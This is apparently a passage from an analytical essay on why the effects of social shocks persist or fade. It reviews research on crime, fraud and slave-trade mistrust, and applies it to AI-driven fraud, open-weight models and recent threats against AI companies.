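The size of a shock is a poor guide to how long its effects last. Homicides in Albania rose sixfold in a year and returned to their old level about four years later. Madoff had only about 10,000 clients, but in 2012 people who had never met him were still keeping their money away from other advisers. Size could still matter within one place, as it does in the threshold model, where a slightly larger threat pushes the town past its threshold. Testing this requires similar communities that suffered shocks of different sizes. The Russian regions come closest, but survey errors could have produced much of the difference between them.

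*Duration* explains the difference somewhat better. Crack markets were violent for about a decade, long enough for boys who grew up among armed teenagers to carry weapons in their own teens. The Albanian collapse lasted months. But a long shock does not always leave a lasting habit. Americans lived with forged banknotes for decades and stopped checking their money once they had little reason to.

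A *durable stock* is not enough to keep a harm going, because killings fell in both Albania and the United States while most of the guns were probably still around. Harm can also last without a stock, as it did after Madoff's fraud, which left no equipment behind. But a stock may make a relapse easier, since a family that has buried a rifle can quickly rearm.

*Loss of contact* fits several of the cases of distrust. A shopkeeper had to keep taking money, so he found out every day whether the notes were good, but a saver who moved her money to a bank never found out that her old adviser was honest. However, contact reduces fear only if what people see is reassuring. The young men who armed themselves during the crack epidemic met each other constantly, and what they saw gave them good reason to be afraid.

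The remaining explanation is *easy verification*. A shopkeeper could recognise a standard banknote at a glance, but a teenager can't safely check whether a stranger has a gun, and a saver can't easily check an adviser's accounts. This explanation fits the cases of distrust best. However, Albanians stopped killing each other without any new way to tell who was armed. The banknotes are also only one success, and in that case the police removed most of the forgeries as well.

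With so few cases, an explanation can easily fit by chance. If someone tossed a coin to predict whether the effects of each of the eight shocks lasted or faded, they would get at least seven right in about 3.5 per cent of attempts. With five sets of eight tosses, the chance that at least one set does this well is about 16 per cent. People who already know what happened also have some freedom in deciding what counts as a long shock or an easy check.

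### Why studies of lasting harm outnumber the rest

Researchers studied the crack epidemic, Albania's pyramid schemes and Chinese imports partly because the damage was so great. A fraud whose effects faded within six months would leave them little to study. In *Persistence*, a review of research on the long-run effects of history, Voth (2020) accepts that publication adds to this bias towards lasting harm, because few papers report that a past event had no lasting effect.

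Voth gives the example of witch-hunting. He knows of no paper showing that people in places that once persecuted witches are more hostile to women today, though one might expect this for much the same reasons that researchers give for the persistence of anti-Semitism. He suspects that the link can't be proved, and such failures hardly ever appear in surveys of the subject.

Researchers can also test many pairings of historical events with modern attitudes. Twenty of each make 400 pairs, and about 20 of those would pass the usual 5 per cent test for significance even if none were really connected. Once researchers find a pattern, they can easily think of a reason for it. Voth suggests that they register in advance which patterns they expect to find.

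A harm can also fade and then return, which a comparison of only two dates would miss. Voth describes a study by Ochsner and Roesel of Austrian towns that Ottoman armies attacked on their way to Vienna in 1529 and 1683. These towns were no more right-wing than others during the twentieth century, but they became so after 2005, when the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union. Politicians had revived an old hostility, but someone who compared only the sieges and recent votes might conclude that it had lasted for more than three centuries. A harm can return in this way if somebody finds the memory of it useful, even without an equilibrium or a stock of weapons to sustain it.

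### The slave trade and mistrust in Africa

*The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) provides the best-known evidence that distrust can last for generations. It combines records of slave shipments with a 2005 survey of Africans. About a century after the slave trade ended, people from the ethnic groups that lost the most members to it were less likely to trust their relatives, their neighbours, their own ethnic group and their local government.

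The history makes this plausible. Early on, most captives came from wars and large raids. Later, people increasingly seized or tricked those around them, partly so they could trade captives for guns and iron weapons to protect themselves. In the 1840s the missionary Sigismund Koelle interviewed 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone. Kidnappers had taken just over 40 per cent of them, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20 per cent. In such conditions, it made sense for parents to teach their children to distrust others.

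But the distrust might have come first, if groups whose members already distrusted each other sold more people into slavery. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore used each group's distance from the coast to predict how many slaves the traders took. Africans from further inland are more trusting today. Distance from the coast has no clear connection with trust in Europe or Asia, where this slave trade did not operate, so living near the sea probably does not itself lower trust.

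They also tried to separate the beliefs people carry with them from the conditions they live in. For each person, they measured how many slaves the traders had taken from her ethnic group, and how many from the place where she now lives. Someone who moves keeps her upbringing but has new neighbours and local officials. The number taken from the ethnic group had at least twice as much effect as the number taken from the place.

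If a family left the imagined scam town and soon began answering the phone again, the town's behaviour must have been keeping it cautious. In Africa, families who moved seem to have kept most of their caution. That is some evidence against an equilibrium in which people are wary mainly because their present neighbours are untrustworthy, although local conditions mattered too. It fits better with parents passing on a rule that each generation relaxes only a little.

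Voth points out that poverty and distrust can reinforce each other, and considers the comparison involving people who moved crucial for separating the two. Even this comparison is imperfect because attitudes form early, so an adult who grew up poor and then moved to a richer place could still have attitudes shaped by childhood poverty.

Nunn and Wantchekon do not know whether the distrust is permanent. Some societies may have settled into a low-trust equilibrium, or the effects of the slave trade, which lasted more than 400 years, may not have worn off yet. They cite research by Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln on Germany, which was divided for 45 years. After reunification, East Germans favoured more government intervention than West Germans, and the researchers expected that difference to take another 20 to 40 years to disappear.

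Nobody has established that attitudes fade in proportion to the length of the shock. If they did, the effects of a 400-year slave trade would take roughly 180 to 360 years to vanish, so we would expect to find them after one century. The effects of a five-year AI disruption would be gone in two to four and a half years. The German estimate is also doubtful. Voth cites evidence that the east had lower church attendance and more Communist voters before the country was divided, so the division may not have caused the whole difference.

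### Why maps can mislead

Places near each other tend to be alike, which is a problem for any study that compares them. Northern Italy is richer than southern Italy, so almost anything that was once more common in the north will appear to predict wealth. Even without such a regional difference, fifty neighbouring towns with similar histories and incomes may provide only a few independent pieces of evidence.

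*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) shows that similarities between nearby places can make unrelated variables appear related. Conley and Kelly simulated 250 scattered towns and gave each two random values, one for its "history" and one for its "modern outcome". The two were unrelated, but nearby towns had similar values of each. Researchers often judge a result by its *t-statistic*, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. When there is no effect, the t-statistic should be further than 2 from zero about 5 per cent of the time. In the simulation, it was further than 2 from zero 38 per cent of the time and further than 4 from zero 8 per cent of the time. For estimating an average, the 250 towns provided about as much information as 12 independent ones.

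Conley and Kelly re-examined 30 prominent studies of persistence, with controls for broad geographical patterns and wider margins of error. Only two results remained significant at the 5 per cent level. The link between the slave trade and distrust of neighbours held up after a simple adjustment for latitude and longitude but not in the fuller test, where the p-value was 0.58. This means that if the slave trade had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong more than half the time.

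The controls must have removed most of the pattern. With the same controls and ordinary margins of error, the p-value was even higher, at 0.74, so the wider margins were not the main reason it failed.

It is less clear which controls did this. Besides the geographical patterns, Conley and Kelly added indicators for three regions around large Nigerian cities. The geographical patterns accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation in slave exports, so much of the controls' effect may have come from the three indicators. If slave traders took unusually many people from those regions, the indicators could have removed part of the effect that Nunn and Wantchekon were trying to measure.

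Voth, who co-wrote one of the criticised studies, had already replied to Kelly's 2019 paper of the same name. He objected that Kelly had tested only the simplest version of each result. One of the studies Kelly tested linked Protestantism to literacy in nineteenth-century Prussia. In the simple version, random noise predicted literacy better than Protestantism did 56 per cent of the time, but this fell to 1 per cent once Voth included the study's full controls. He also argued that the problem affects any research that uses maps, and that economists already have standard ways to deal with it.

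The 2024 paper largely meets the first objection, because Conley and Kelly used the version of each regression with the most controls. The Prussian result was still not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.12. But they tested only one regression from each study, and for the slave trade it was not the comparison based on people who had moved. That comparison may be more robust, although it doesn't fully solve the problem, since the movers' ancestors also came from places near each other.

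Conley and Kelly stress that a failed test shows only that these data can't establish an effect of history, not that there was none. The African study is therefore still a reason to take very long-lasting distrust seriously, but it is not strong enough to show that a shock can cause it.

The same problem could affect the research on Madoff, Chinese imports and the Russian recession, all of which compares places. Those studies measured the same places before and after the shock, which removes the effect of fixed differences between places. But neighbouring places also tend to change together, so the studies' margins of error could still be too narrow.

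### Whether an AI shock can end

A lasting harm counts as hysteresis only if its cause has gone, and some AI models can't be withdrawn. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, which are the numbers that training produces. People with a copy can run the model on their own machines, and the developer can't switch those copies off.

Open-weight models are slightly less capable than the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at about 4.4 months,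 based on the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete.

These figures may be too low. An analysis called *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests.

If governments shut down every closed model tomorrow, anyone with powerful enough computers could still run software about as good as the best of three to ten months earlier. Governments could try to stop the release of new open-weight models, but Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in 2026 and declined to impose one. A ban would not remove the copies people already have. This lag matters little for voice cloning, because existing software can already fool people's relatives.

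The technology is thus very unlikely to be withdrawn. But an AI shock could still end the way banknote forgery did, with the technology still available and the rate of harm close to zero.

Some harms are more likely to fade than others. Fraud could become rare even if voice-cloning software remained free, since phone companies and banks can block much of it. Forged recordings are harder to deal with, and governments have little reason to stop legal uses of AI that put people out of work.

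The gap between closed and open models might give defenders a little time. A bank could use the newest closed model to look for weaknesses in its security and fix them before a similar model became available to download. This advantage would be small if criminals could use the closed model too.

Where fraud stays common, people remain suspicious because they are still exposed to it, and the remedy is to reduce the fraud. Encouraging a whole town to start answering its phones on the same weekend would be a good approach if the suspicion had become self-reinforcing, but it would be harmful while most callers were still fraudsters.

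Continuing exposure and hysteresis can also occur together. In the threshold model, a remaining threat too weak to make residents of a peaceful town start arming themselves was enough to keep residents arming in a town where they had already started. Similarly, a society that reduced AI fraud by two-thirds might see no improvement in trust, and it would be hard to tell how much of the distrust came from the remaining fraud and how much from people's reactions to each other.

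### Violence and arming because of AI

Some people have already turned to violence over AI. In April 2026, somebody threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The police found a manifesto that called for killing AI executives and investors. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty.

*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes the attack as part of a surge in threats. Five days after it, a man followed an employee into the lobby of Anthropic, another AI company, and told a guard that somebody was going to kill one of the company's executives. He left without violence. Another man allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's employees. Ellis and colleagues wrote in July that there had been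 many threats but only one "serious attempt at harm".

Local disputes over data centres have also become hostile. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, report threats against officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026) adds that a Michigan township treasurer resigned in tears after death threats and that officials elsewhere have faced shootings, though Gizchina is a technology news site and a weak source for the shootings. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reports that protesters wrecked an AI laboratory in September and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres.

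These incidents are serious for the people involved but far too rare to affect national murder totals. Based on the FBI's latest rate, the United States had about 14,000 murders in 2025, and the number fell steeply in the first half of 2026 while threats against AI companies rose.

Anxiety about AI is much more widespread than violence. *The Violent AI Backlash* (IntelligentHQ, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of Americans earning less than $50,000 a year fear AI will replace jobs their families depend on. Very few of them have attacked anybody, so this fear alone is a poor predictor of violence. Experts cited in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) think describing AI as inevitable and disruptive adds to people's desperation. If they are right, companies could remove part of the cause by changing how they describe their products.

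It is uncertain whether the violence will grow. McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, examines the question using the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. A movement could outlast the grievance that started it, especially if its members come to depend on each other or if arrests give them a new grievance. But AI companies are still building data centres and releasing new models, so the present anger is not evidence of what would happen if they stopped.

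The attacks also differ from the defensive arming that spread through American cities and Albanian villages. Defensive arming spreads because people fear their neighbours, whereas the attackers targeted executives, officials and buildings. Technology executives are reconsidering their security, but an executive who hires a bodyguard gives other families no reason to buy a gun.

Reports of threats against companies can't show whether households are buying guns because of AI. Sales figures alone can't either, because they don't record why people buy. A survey could ask recent buyers whether AI-related crime, job loss or unrest had influenced them, and whether they had bought a gun because people around them were doing so. The second question would matter more for persistence, because people who are arming against each other could keep buying guns after their fear of AI had gone.
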